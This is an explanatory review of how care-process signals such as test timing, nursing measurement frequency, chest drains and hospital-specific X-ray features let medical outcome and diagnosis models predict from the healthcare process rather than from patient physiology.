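# Care-process signals in medical outcome prediction: telling whether a model reads the patient or the healthcare system

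## Patient state and care process in a medical record

Hospitals and researchers train computer models to predict which patients will die, get worse or return to hospital within a month. The models learn from records of past care, which reflect both the patient state and the way staff organised and delivered the care. The patient state is the patient's actual physiology and disease, whether or not anyone has measured it. A care-process signal is a feature of the data that comes from the care, such as the hour of a blood test, the technique of an X-ray or the name of the hospital. Both the patient state and care-process signals can predict death, so an accurate prediction does not by itself show that a model has learned anything about disease.

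Doctors use the white blood cell count to look for infection, leukaemia and failing bone marrow, and a count outside the normal range is usually bad news. Yet Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, found that patients at two Boston hospitals with a normal count from a 4 am test had worse three-year survival (85%) than patients with an abnormal count from a 4 pm test (91 to 93%). This makes little biological sense. They suggest that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test ordered at that hour is a sign of illness even when the count is normal.

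### Scoring a model on outcomes

Developers train and score an outcome-anchored model on what later happened to the patient, such as death, rather than on an expert's label. A model scored on expert labels gets the best score by agreeing with the expert every time, even when the expert is wrong. For example, if a radiologist misses a tumour on a chest X-ray and a model trained to reproduce the radiologist's readings flags it, the scoring counts the model as wrong.

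When the labels are deaths within a year instead of radiologists' readings, the radiologists' accuracy no longer limits the model's measured performance. A radiologist's opinion becomes another forecast, which can be wrong in the same way as the model's. If the radiologist judges a film harmless, the model rates the patient as high risk, and the patient dies within the year, the model's prediction counts as correct. Over thousands of patients, a model can score higher than the radiologists whose readings would otherwise have been used to grade it.

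When a model is scored against recorded deaths, any signal that helps predict death improves its score, whether it reflects a doctor's worry or a failing heart. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, distinguish diagnosis from prognosis. Which disease a patient has generally does not depend on what the doctor believes or does, but the patient's prospects do, because any prognosis assumes a certain standard of care. Outcome-anchored models make prognoses, so care has already shaped the outcomes they predict.

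Two scores are common in claims about such models. One is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, a model might give risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who died, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The model ranks the patient who died higher in five of the six pairs, all except the one with risks of 0.3 and 0.4, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

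AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83, though the forecasts are now much too low. Log loss also reflects how high or low the forecasts are. Each patient's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result, and log loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. A death forecast at 0.8 has a penalty of 0.22, and a death forecast at 0.3 has a penalty of 1.20. The original five forecasts have a log loss of 0.45, and the halved ones 0.64. Giving every patient a risk of 0.4, the true death rate in this group, would score 0.67.

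Neither score depends on where the information came from. Suppose 10 of 100 patients die, and doctors had ordered an overnight blood test for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 survivors. A model given only whether each patient had the test, not its result, reaches an AUC of 0.80 (counting ties as half). This model is a process-only baseline, a comparison model given care-process data and no measured physiology. If the patients used for evaluation are chosen so that those who died and those who survived had overnight tests equally often, the same model's AUC drops to 0.5. These patients form a matched test set, in which patients with and without the outcome have similar care-process variables.

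### From the patient to the record

Care-process signals predict outcomes because of a chain of events that starts in the patient's body, for example with a spreading infection in someone on a ward.

1. The patient's blood pressure falls. This is a change in patient state.
2. A nurse notices, and a doctor begins to suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.
3. The doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test (lactate tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) and starts antibiotics.
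4. Each of these acts leaves an entry in the record, with a time attached. The test results arrive later as further entries.
5. The antibiotics change the patient state, and with it the chance of death.

The doctor then looks at the patient again and the cycle repeats. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe the same loop of physiology, belief and action, and call the entries that come from the clinician's decisions "clinician-initiated data". Much of the data given to a model was shaped by someone's judgement before it entered the database.

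The biomedical informatics researchers George Hripcsak and David Albers (2013) wrote in *Next-generation phenotyping of electronic health records* that the record "reflects complex processes aside from the patient's physiological state", and they wanted researchers to study it as an object in its own right. Agniel and colleagues sum up this view by calling such data an indirect measure of the patient's true state. For instance, the date on a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, which may be years after the disease began. The billing code for the same visit may depend more on reimbursement rules than on why the patient came. In earlier work on a large clinical database, Hripcsak and colleagues found diseases that appeared to follow their own effects, probably because clinicians record the findings first and the diagnosis afterwards.

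*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) presents the chain as a formal diagram. Hidden physiology influences a hidden intention to order a test, that intention determines whether the test happens, and a laboratory value exists only if it happens. In the diagram, the hospital affects both which patients arrive and how readily staff test them.

Their small example has four patients. Doctors order a lactate test for patients A and B, with results of 4.2 and 1.1, but not for C or D. A model usually needs a number in every cell, so an analyst fills the two gaps with −1, an impossible value. Because −1 marks the untested patients, the lactate column records every ordering decision, even if the analyst deletes a separate "lactate ordered" column.

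Shahin and colleagues object to treating C and D as ordinary missing data and estimating their results. They argue that a missing value is one that somebody generated and then lost, whereas C and D had no specimen and no assay. Both patients do have some level of lactate in their blood, but if doctors order the test partly because of what they suspect the level to be, the levels among tested patients are a poor guide to the rest. Shahin and colleagues prove that in this situation, the record is not enough to determine how lactate is distributed among untested patients. Therefore, no calculation within a single dataset can determine how much of the predictive information belongs to the value and how much to the order, even with more patients from the same hospital.

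Whether and when staff measure something carries information regardless of the result, an effect generally called informative presence. Statisticians often break it into two steps. *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes* (2024) distinguishes a visiting process, which determines when a patient comes to the clinic, from an observation process, which determines whether anyone records the measurement during the visit. Some statisticians use "informative presence" only for the first step and call the second "informative observation". The measurement can be missing from most visits. *Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) reports that in All of Us, a large American research programme, even patients with at least one glucose result had glucose measured at a median of 9.1% of their outpatient visits.

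Sicker patients have more data in their medical records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted entries for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care and compared the counts with the standard grade that anaesthetists give to a patient's general health. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A model could therefore sort many of these patients by severity using only the number of entries in their records.

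### Three kinds of care-process signal

Care-process signals differ in why they predict, and the reason affects what a doctor can do with the prediction.

A clinical-judgement signal exists because a clinician was worried, or not worried, about the patient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one in a model that predicts death from pneumonia and was built so that people could inspect every part of it. One input was blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function with a normal value of roughly 10 to 20. Most patients had a 0 for this input because staff had not measured it or had assumed it to be normal, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors typically do not order the test for patients who appear healthy. The 0 therefore partly reflects the doctor's impression at the bedside, which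 may rest on observations that appear nowhere else in the data.

Such a signal can be accurate on average and still mislead about an individual patient. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues imagine a clinician who orders a test because she suspects a condition with a poor prognosis. The result is normal, and she rules the condition out. A model that relies on the test order may still rate the patient as high risk because of her original suspicion.

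A setting signal identifies the place, machine or workflow, and predicts outcomes because sicker patients pass through it, even if nobody was worried about the particular patient. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024) describes how hospitals routinely draw blood from inpatients in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. An early-morning blood test therefore often means that the patient was in hospital, and inpatients die more often than people who visit a clinic in the afternoon. This explains part of the 4 am puzzle. When Agniel and colleagues adjusted for the clinical setting, the link between hour and survival weakened but did not disappear. Off-hours tests for patients who looked unwell probably explain some of the remaining link, which would make the hour of a blood test both a setting signal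 and a clinical-judgement signal.

Researchers have mistaken such patterns for biology. The same review describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but later work traced at least part of it to staff sampling sicker patients more intensively.

A treatment signal records treatment, which itself changes the outcome. The best-known case, described by Caruana and colleagues, is also about pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method.

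The project was also testing a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. If used as planned, a model that rated asthmatics as low risk would have recommended sending them home, where they would not receive the care that had lowered their risk.

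Ordinary testing would not have caught this. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so the asthma rule would have improved predictions for them too. The project's researchers reasoned that if the rule system had learned the pattern, the neural networks surely had as well. They could have repaired that fault, but they could not inspect the networks for others like it, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients despite its lower accuracy.

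Caruana and colleagues later trained their own readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It reached an AUC of 0.857, and it too scored asthma as protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but had not confirmed it. An expert can easily repair a readable model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

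One entry in a record can belong to all three kinds. For example, admission to intensive care shows that a doctor was worried, identifies a ward full of very sick people, and brings treatment that may save the patient. The first two raise the predicted risk, and the third can lower it.

### Why this is not leakage

Leakage is a separate fault, in which developers train or test a model on information that was not yet available at the time of the prediction. It often comes from careless handling of timestamps. The practical guide *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives the example of a nurse who enters a wound observation at 10:13 but records its time as 8:20, her estimate of when she saw the patient. If a developer uses the 8:20 time, a model making a prediction at 9:00 will have access to a note the nurse had not yet written.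 Procedure codes can be worse, since staff may review and add them for billing after the patient has gone home.

The remedy is to rebuild the record exactly as it stood at the moment of prediction. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that care-process signals remain even then. If a doctor suspects that a patient is getting worse and orders a lactate test at 8:00, the order is in the record at 9:00, and a model may legitimately use it. Yang and colleagues list two further problems that correct timestamps do not fix. Clinicians' actions may help define the outcome itself, as when researchers date the start of an infection by the first dose of antibiotics. Treatment may also change the outcome, as it did for the asthmatics.

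The two faults also have different effects once a hospital starts using the model. A leaky model loses its advantage at once, because information from the future is no longer available. A model that relies on care-process signals can keep predicting well as long as clinicians order tests and treatments as they did before. However, it may be of little use before clinicians become concerned, when a warning would help most.

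To test for that weakness, researchers need to know when concern began, but records seldom include that time. They instead use a recognition proxy, which is a recorded action such as a blood-culture order, and assume that clinicians suspected the problem by the time of that action. Yang and colleagues warn that the proxy is imperfect because some orders follow a screening protocol and reflect no suspicion, while a doctor may worry for hours before writing anything down.

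## What laboratory orders and their timing reveal about survival

The 4 am white blood cell count is one example from a study of 272 common laboratory tests, in which Agniel and colleagues compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted whether patients would be alive three years later. Their data covered everyone who visited Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2005 and July 2006, except people over 89 and those of unknown age or sex. That left 669,452 patients, including people who came only to a clinic or an emergency department.

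### How the comparison worked

The researchers included every test with a numeric result that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 of these patients during the year, except HIV-related tests, which they removed for privacy. If a patient had the same test several times, the researchers picked one at random. They then looked back, as far as July 2001, for the patient's previous test of the same type.

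The hospitals' data did not contain dates of death, so the outcome was whether the record showed the patient as alive on 27 July 2009. Follow-up ranged from three to almost four years, and a patient who died the day after a test counted the same as one who died three years later. The hospitals found most deaths by matching patients to a national death file, so errors in patients' details would have left some deaths unrecorded.

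For each test, the researchers sorted the information into two groups. The result group held the measured value and any flag marking it as high or low. The timing group held the hour and day of the week of the order. When there was an earlier test of the same type, they also built models that used the results and timing of both tests and the number of hours between them.

The researchers started with a model that had only the patient's age, sex and race, then added the test result, its timing or both, and checked which version predicted survival best. The version with timing but not the result is a process-only baseline for a single test. All the models were generalised additive models, a type of regression that can fit curves as well as straight lines. The white blood cell count needs a curve because survival is lower at both very low and very high counts.

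### The white blood cell count

At the end of the study, 95.0% of all patients were alive. Of the 227,505 patients who had a white blood cell count during the year, 92.9% were alive, which implies about 96.1% among those who did not have one. Tested patients averaged 47.7 years old, compared with 43.8 for the whole group. After adjusting for age, sex and race, Agniel and colleagues found that the odds of death were 1.45 times as high in patients with the test. The unadjusted survival rates give an odds ratio of about 1.9, so differences in age, sex and race account for roughly half of the excess.

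Survival also varied with the test result. It was 94.3% for patients with a normal count, 86.7% for those with a low count and 87.9% for those with a high one. But these differences can disappear or reverse when the tests are taken at different times. The table compares normal counts taken at a worrying time with abnormal counts taken at a more ordinary one.

| Timing of the normal count | Survival, normal count | Timing of the abnormal counts | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
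|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am | 85.4% | 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The weekday effect is the weakest of the three. Patients with a normal count on a Sunday survived at about the same rate as patients with an abnormal count on a Wednesday, and the small differences could be due to chance. The interval since the previous count has the largest effect. Of the patients with a normal count less than a day after the previous one, 21.1% had died by the end of the study. Among patients who had gone at least a year without a count, 2.6% of those with a low result and 4.7% of those with a high result had died.

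Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors do not usually repeat a blood count within a day, or order one on a weekend, unless they believe the patient is sick. Choosing one test per patient at random probably strengthens the pattern. For someone with 30 counts from a long hospital stay and one from a check-up, the chosen count will nearly always be from the stay, and most of those were taken soon after another count.

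In October 2018 the BMJ corrected the graph in which Agniel and colleagues plotted survival by hour. The vertical axis had run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.6 to 1.0. A reader using the original graph would have put survival after a normal 4 am count at roughly 64% instead of 85%. The correction did not change the study's results.

### Results across all the tests

The order alone, without its result or timing, predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). The threshold for statistical significance was 0.05 divided by 272, because with so many tests some would otherwise appear significant by chance.

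For 211 of the 233 tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die than patients of the same age, sex and race who did not. Blood gas tests, which measure oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity, had some of the strongest links with death. For the other 22 tests, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These tests include cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Informative presence can therefore raise or lower a patient's predicted risk, depending on why doctors usually order the test.

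In the paper's best-known comparison, reported in the abstract, Agniel and colleagues found that a test's timing predicted survival more accurately than its result for 118 of 174 tests (68%). This figure comes from models that used pairs of consecutive tests. The researchers built such models for 210 tests, but the 174 exclude 36 for which neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 56% of all 210 tests.

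In the pair models, combining a test's result with its timing predicted survival better than either one alone for 127 of the 210 tests. Timing alone was best for 21, including folate and triglycerides, and the result alone was best for 26, including fibrinogen (a clotting protein) and testosterone.

The results were more even for the models of a single test, which had no interval to use. Agniel and colleagues built these models for 248 tests and recorded which single variable best predicted survival when added to age, sex and race.

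| Best single variable | Single-test models (248 tests) | Pair models (210 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the result | 106 | 56 |
| High or low flag | 20 | 12 |
| Hour of the day | 104 | 47 |
| Day of the week | 14 | 7 |
| Time since the previous test | not available | 76 |
| None better than age, sex and race | 4 | 12 |

With one measurement per patient, the value was the best predictor of survival for 106 laboratory tests and the hour was best for 104. Including tests for which the result's flag or the weekday was best brings the totals to 126 for results and 118 for timing. With two measurements, timing was best for 130 tests and results for 68, and the interval between measurements accounted for more than half of the 130. The two comparisons cover different sets of tests, and the second includes only patients with an earlier measurement. Even so, much of timing's advantage in predicting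 survival seems to come from how soon doctors repeated a test.

The pattern was different for readmission to hospital within 30 days. In the pair models, timing predicted readmission better than the result did for 56 of 70 tests (80%), a larger share than for survival. The hour was the best single variable for 46 of 107 tests, the result for 16 and the interval for 11.

In the pair models for survival, whether the result or the timing predicted better also depended on the test. The result did better for lactate, troponin (a sign of heart damage) and oxygen in arterial blood, all of which can reveal an immediate threat to life. Timing did better for sodium, potassium, glucose and creatinine, which doctors order for a much wider range of patients. Most of those patients probably have results near the normal range, so the hour or the interval may better distinguish the sick from the well.

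### Limits of the comparison

Each model compared the timing of one test with its result, which is a narrower kind of information. A sodium result describes one substance in the blood, but a doctor who orders a sodium test at 4 am has usually heard the patient's complaint, examined the patient and decided that the test could not wait until morning. Agniel and colleagues point out that the hour of the order captures some of this judgement, most of which appears nowhere else in the record. It is therefore unsurprising that the hour often predicts death better than the sodium result does.

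A fairer comparison between the timing of tests and their results would use more than one result per patient. For example, *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* (2026) describes an index of how many of a patient's laboratory results are abnormal. The researchers measured it in intensive-care patients with sepsis 24 to 48 hours after admission. It predicted death within 28 days even after they adjusted for severity at admission and early organ support, although it only modestly improved the ranking of patients by risk. Agniel and colleagues did not test whether the timing of all tests together predicts survival better than all their results together, which requires models that combine every order.

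Their counts also show how often timing predicted survival better, but not by how much. The researchers kept the models simple so that the two sides would be comparable, and did not aim to predict survival accurately.

In the white cell example, the clinical setting explains part of the link between the hour of the test and survival, but the models comparing timing with results across 174 tests did not adjust for setting. They also pooled the two hospitals and did not separate clinics or individual doctors. In the 118 tests where timing predicted survival better than results, its advantage therefore reflects both setting and clinical judgement, and the study cannot show how much each contributed.

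Agniel and colleagues accept that biology could also explain part of the hour's predictive value, since some substances in the blood rise and fall over the day even under controlled conditions. Cortisol, for instance, normally peaks in the morning, so a level that is ordinary at 8 am may be abnormal at midnight. A rhythm that everyone shares would mainly help a model interpret the test result, and would do less to explain why the hour predicts death without the result.

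### The same comparison in intensive care

All patients in intensive care are inpatients, so the difference between a clinic and a ward cannot explain why the timing of their laboratory tests predicts death. In *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality* (2019), Zhang, Goyal and colleagues studied about 52,000 adults in intensive care at a third Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, between 2001 and 2012. About 12% died in hospital.

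The researchers used data on 12 blood tests from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. For each test, they built one model from the result alone and a second that also included the number of times staff had run the test, the time of day and the time since admission. They trained both models on nine-tenths of the patients and measured the AUC on the rest.

The extra information raised the AUC for nine of the 12 tests. The largest gain was for glucose, from 0.555 to 0.630. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.671 for creatinine and from 0.610 to 0.634 for the white blood cell count, but by only 0.008 for bilirubin. It did not clearly improve for albumin, haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) or potassium.

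The count of nine uses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 for each test. Dividing that threshold by the number of tests, as Agniel and colleagues did, would leave five: glucose, creatinine, bicarbonate, blood acidity and arterial oxygen. None of the models was accurate, and the best had an AUC of 0.692. Zhang and colleagues did not build a model from timing alone, so their study shows that adding timing to a test result improves prediction, but not that timing alone can predict better than the result.

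In intensive care, patients whose white blood cell count was taken between midnight and 6 am had the lowest mortality, and those tested between 6 pm and midnight had the highest. This is the reverse of what Agniel and colleagues found. Mortality was also lowest in the early morning for creatinine, sodium, glucose and most other tests. Arterial oxygen was an exception, as patients tested between midnight and 6 am had a high risk of death.

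Zhang and colleagues suggest that close monitoring at night may catch dangerous changes in time to treat them. If so, the hour of a test partly reflects treatment. Routine is another possible explanation, as *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that patients with worrying symptoms may have tests outside the usual early-morning blood draws. In intensive care, an early-morning count may therefore be routine, while an evening count may be a response to trouble. But most of a large hospital's patients are at home at 4 am, so among all of them a test at that hour is a sign of illness.

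Glucose records from a New York hospital support the idea that the meaning of a test's timing depends on where the patient is. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* compares comatose, tube-fed patients in a neurological intensive care unit with regular visitors to an outpatient clinic. Staff in the unit measured glucose at roughly regular intervals, largely regardless of how sick each patient was. Clinic patients had tests mostly when they fell ill, or for screening and to monitor chronic disease. A model that learned what timing means in one group could easily make wrong predictions for the other, and the same problem can arise between hospitals.

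How mortality varied with the number of measurements also depended on the test. For creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, mortality was lowest in patients with one to three measurements on the first day and highest in those with more than ten. For glucose and potassium, it was lowest in patients with six to ten. Patients with no glucose test had the highest mortality of any glucose group.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that one reason untested patients might do badly is that doctors typically stop treatment when a patient has very little chance of survival. They also warn that the same number of tests can have different causes. Repeated oxygen measurements may mean that a patient's lungs are failing, or that the patient is on a ventilator and staff are following a routine.

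### Intervals and missing tests

Agniel and colleagues cite an analysis that predates the Boston study, in which Pivovarov examined 70 laboratory tests in 14,000 patients and found that the time between consecutive measurements adds information beyond the result.

Two of the Boston researchers, Weber and Kohane, had also studied this interval. In *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records* (2013), they define the repeat interval as the time a physician takes to repeat a test for the same patient. They treat it as evidence of what physicians know about a patient's health, including things nobody entered in the record. Doctors tend to repeat a test soon after a worrying result and wait longer after a reassuring one, so Weber and Kohane were able to derive normal ranges for 97 tests from these intervals.

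The interval between tests reflects the patient's condition as well as the care process. If a potassium result is dangerously high, the doctor will probably order another test within hours, so the short interval is partly a result of the first reading. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers with insurance claims, which list tests but not their results, could use short repeat intervals to guess which results were abnormal. A process-only baseline that includes intervals therefore contains some indirect information about physiology, even though it has no measured values.

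The hour of a test can also indicate a particular disease. Hripcsak and Albers, cited by Agniel and colleagues, found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am.

By contrast, the timing of diagnosis codes had relatively little predictive value in a study by Dahlem, which Agniel and colleagues also cite. Agniel and colleagues suggest that laboratory orders may reveal more about what clinicians are thinking than the diagnoses they record. Doctors order tests while they are still unsure, and usually enter a diagnosis code later.

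A test that nobody ordered can also be informative. In *Informative missingness*, Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023) examined patterns of missing laboratory results across 15 sites and argue that these gaps could reflect both the course of a patient's disease and the conditions that clinicians were worried about. Gaps need careful interpretation, because a missing blood urea nitrogen result was a good sign in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, while a missing glucose test was a bad sign in intensive care.

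### How often nurses record vital signs

Nurses decide how often to check a patient's vital signs, within limits set by the ward's schedule, and their decisions can predict outcomes in the same way as doctors' orders. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which acute-care patients whose nurses recorded vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest.

*Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality* (2014) covers about 200 adults with severe sepsis on a general medical ward in Uganda, where staff had little capacity for close monitoring. The median patient had 1.1 blood pressure measurements a day, and only 14% had three in the first 24 hours. Each additional daily measurement was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.5), after adjustment for HIV status, anaemia and severity of illness.

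The extra measurements are unlikely to have harmed anyone. Nurses probably checked patients more often when they were worried about them, and they may have noticed things that the severity scores did not capture. How often they measured vital signs did not vary with one standard severity score, and patients with several failing organs had only slightly more blood pressure checks than patients with one.

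However, the researchers calculated the frequency over the whole hospital stay. Some of the extra checks may have come in a patient's last hours, when the patient was clearly dying. The result therefore does not show that a count from the first day would have predicted death.

Nurses also take extra measurements for reasons other than worry. Ghosh, Eshelman and colleagues (2017), in *Description of vital signs data measurement frequency in a medical/surgical unit*, explain that nurses on general wards normally follow a schedule and may measure more often if a patient deteriorates. In practice, staffing also causes departures from the schedule. A patient on a well-staffed ward could have more entries than a sicker patient on a busy one, so the count can reflect both clinical judgement and the setting.

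Researchers can reduce the problem of late measurements by counting only within a fixed period. *Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes* (2026) reports on heart attack patients who had a procedure to open blocked arteries. The main analysis counted nursing records from the first 48 hours only, stopping earlier if the patient had an adverse outcome, went home or died. This excludes the surge of records that follows an adverse outcome. But patients who have one early also have less time to accumulate records, so a fair comparison needs the number of records per hour as well as the total.

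## What X-ray technique, devices and hospital markings reveal to a model

A medical image carries traces of how staff cared for the patient. A chest X-ray can show that the patient was lying down, that a tube was helping with breathing, and which hospital took the image. A neural network trained on medical images receives these traces along with the heart and lungs, and its developers cannot remove them by deleting a field, as they could with the hour of a test in a table.

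Most research on these traces concerns diagnosis. The models learn to detect findings such as pneumonia, usually from labels that software extracted from radiologists' reports, so they aren't trained on patient outcomes. Their results show what a network can detect in an image, but not how well these traces predict death.

### Bedside and upright films

For a standard chest film, the patient stands and the X-rays pass from back to front, which is called the posterior-anterior (PA) view. Patients too ill to stand have an anterior-posterior (AP) film instead, often from a portable machine at the bedside. In an AP film the heart is further from the detector, which can make it look 15 to 20% larger relative to its surroundings, according to *Using Artificial Intelligence to Establish Chest X-Ray Image Recognition Model*.

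Film technique mainly reflects the care setting, because anteroposterior (AP) films tend to come from wards and intensive care units full of sick people. It also reflects clinical judgement when a doctor decides that a particular patient should not leave the bed, and patient state when the patient is unable to stand.

AP films have more abnormal findings. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analysed 112,104 films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of a label for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, were more than three times as high for AP films. Labels for an enlarged heart and for fluid around the lungs were also more common. Some of the difference is probably because patients who get AP films are sicker, and the rest because the AP view changes how the chest looks,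 but the study could not separate the two effects.

A network may need to recognise the view to interpret a film correctly. A heart that looks enlarged on an AP film may be normal, so a model has to adjust for the view when assessing heart size. Evidence that a network can tell AP from PA films therefore does not show that it uses the view as a shortcut.

### Tubes, lines and drains

Most devices on a film are treatment signals. A chest drain, for example, lets out the trapped air that has made a lung collapse. Heart-monitoring leads are instead a clinical-judgement signal if staff attached them out of concern for the patient, or a setting signal if the ward monitors everyone.

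The best-known study of devices is Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues' *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They examined a network that detects 14 conditions, including collapsed lung, on a public collection of 112,120 NIH films. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test films for drains.

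The network's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worse on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a collapsed lung can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

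Drains may not explain the whole gap, because Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also expected the labels to be more reliable for films with drains. But a simple clustering algorithm, which groups films that the network represents similarly, also linked drains to fewer errors. Among the collapsed lungs, 84% in the group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in the group with many.

A model's reliance on drains can also look like bias against a group of patients. Earlier researchers found that networks detected collapsed lung with different accuracy in men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the proportion of X-rays with drains also differed between the sexes. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant.

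Many newer models learn from films and radiology reports instead of a fixed list of labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested how well several of them detect collapsed lung. All but one did better on films with drains than on films without them, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision-recall score. This score is another measure of how well a model ranks patients.

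Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in one such model. They trained a simple classifier on its image features, and the AUC was 0.840 for films with drains and 0.812 for films without. However, they split the films both with and without a collapsed lung by whether a drain was present, so each AUC measured how well the classifier ranked films that all had drains or all lacked them. The presence of a drain cannot help with that ranking, so the small gap is weak evidence that the model ignores drains.

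Their drain labels were also unreliable. Another network had supplied the drain labels for films without a collapsed lung, and it had missed a drain in three of the five films the researchers inspected.

Large general-purpose models respond to devices too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an experiment in which such a model had to tell normal chest films from abnormal ones. "Wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, was among the concepts that most influenced its answers. The researchers call these "visual clues that a doctor was suspicious". That description fits monitor leads better than pacemakers, which are good evidence of a heart-rhythm disorder.

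Two other recent papers suggest that the problem persists. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that alters real films to see how diagnostic networks respond, and its results indicate that leading networks may still rely on shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) used chest drains to test a method for correcting shortcuts. The researchers built training sets in which 75% of collapsed lungs had a drain, slightly less than the 80% in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' test set.

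### Side markers, text and scanner signatures

Radiographers place a small letter or metal token beside the patient to mark the left or right side. Hospitals use different styles of marker, and their machines and software produce images that differ in contrast, sharpness and compression. These differences are setting signals, which help a model when some hospitals or departments have sicker patients than others.

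Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied this with 158,323 chest films from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films, 1.2% of the NIH films and 1.0% of the Indiana films. The researchers used films from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both to train networks to detect pneumonia. The table gives the AUC on held-out films. Its last row is a process-only baseline, which uses the pneumonia rate at each patient's hospital as the prediction and does not use the film.

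| Training films | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| None (hospital rate only) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | 0.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 when tested on both together, but within each hospital it was about as accurate as a network trained there alone. Combining the hospitals adds many pairs in which a Mount Sinai patient has pneumonia and an NIH patient does not. These make up roughly three-quarters of all pairs, and a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. The baseline did this and reached 0.861 without using the films.

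The networks trained at a single hospital were significantly less accurate at the other one. Their AUC was also lower in Indiana, but only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. The metal side markers were a strong clue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

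Even within one hospital, films can reveal where the patient was being treated. About 80% of the Mount Sinai films with a recorded technique were portable. The journal version of the study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reports that a network could still tell whether a portable film came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and was right for all 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was present on 41.1% of the ward films and 32.8% of the emergency films.

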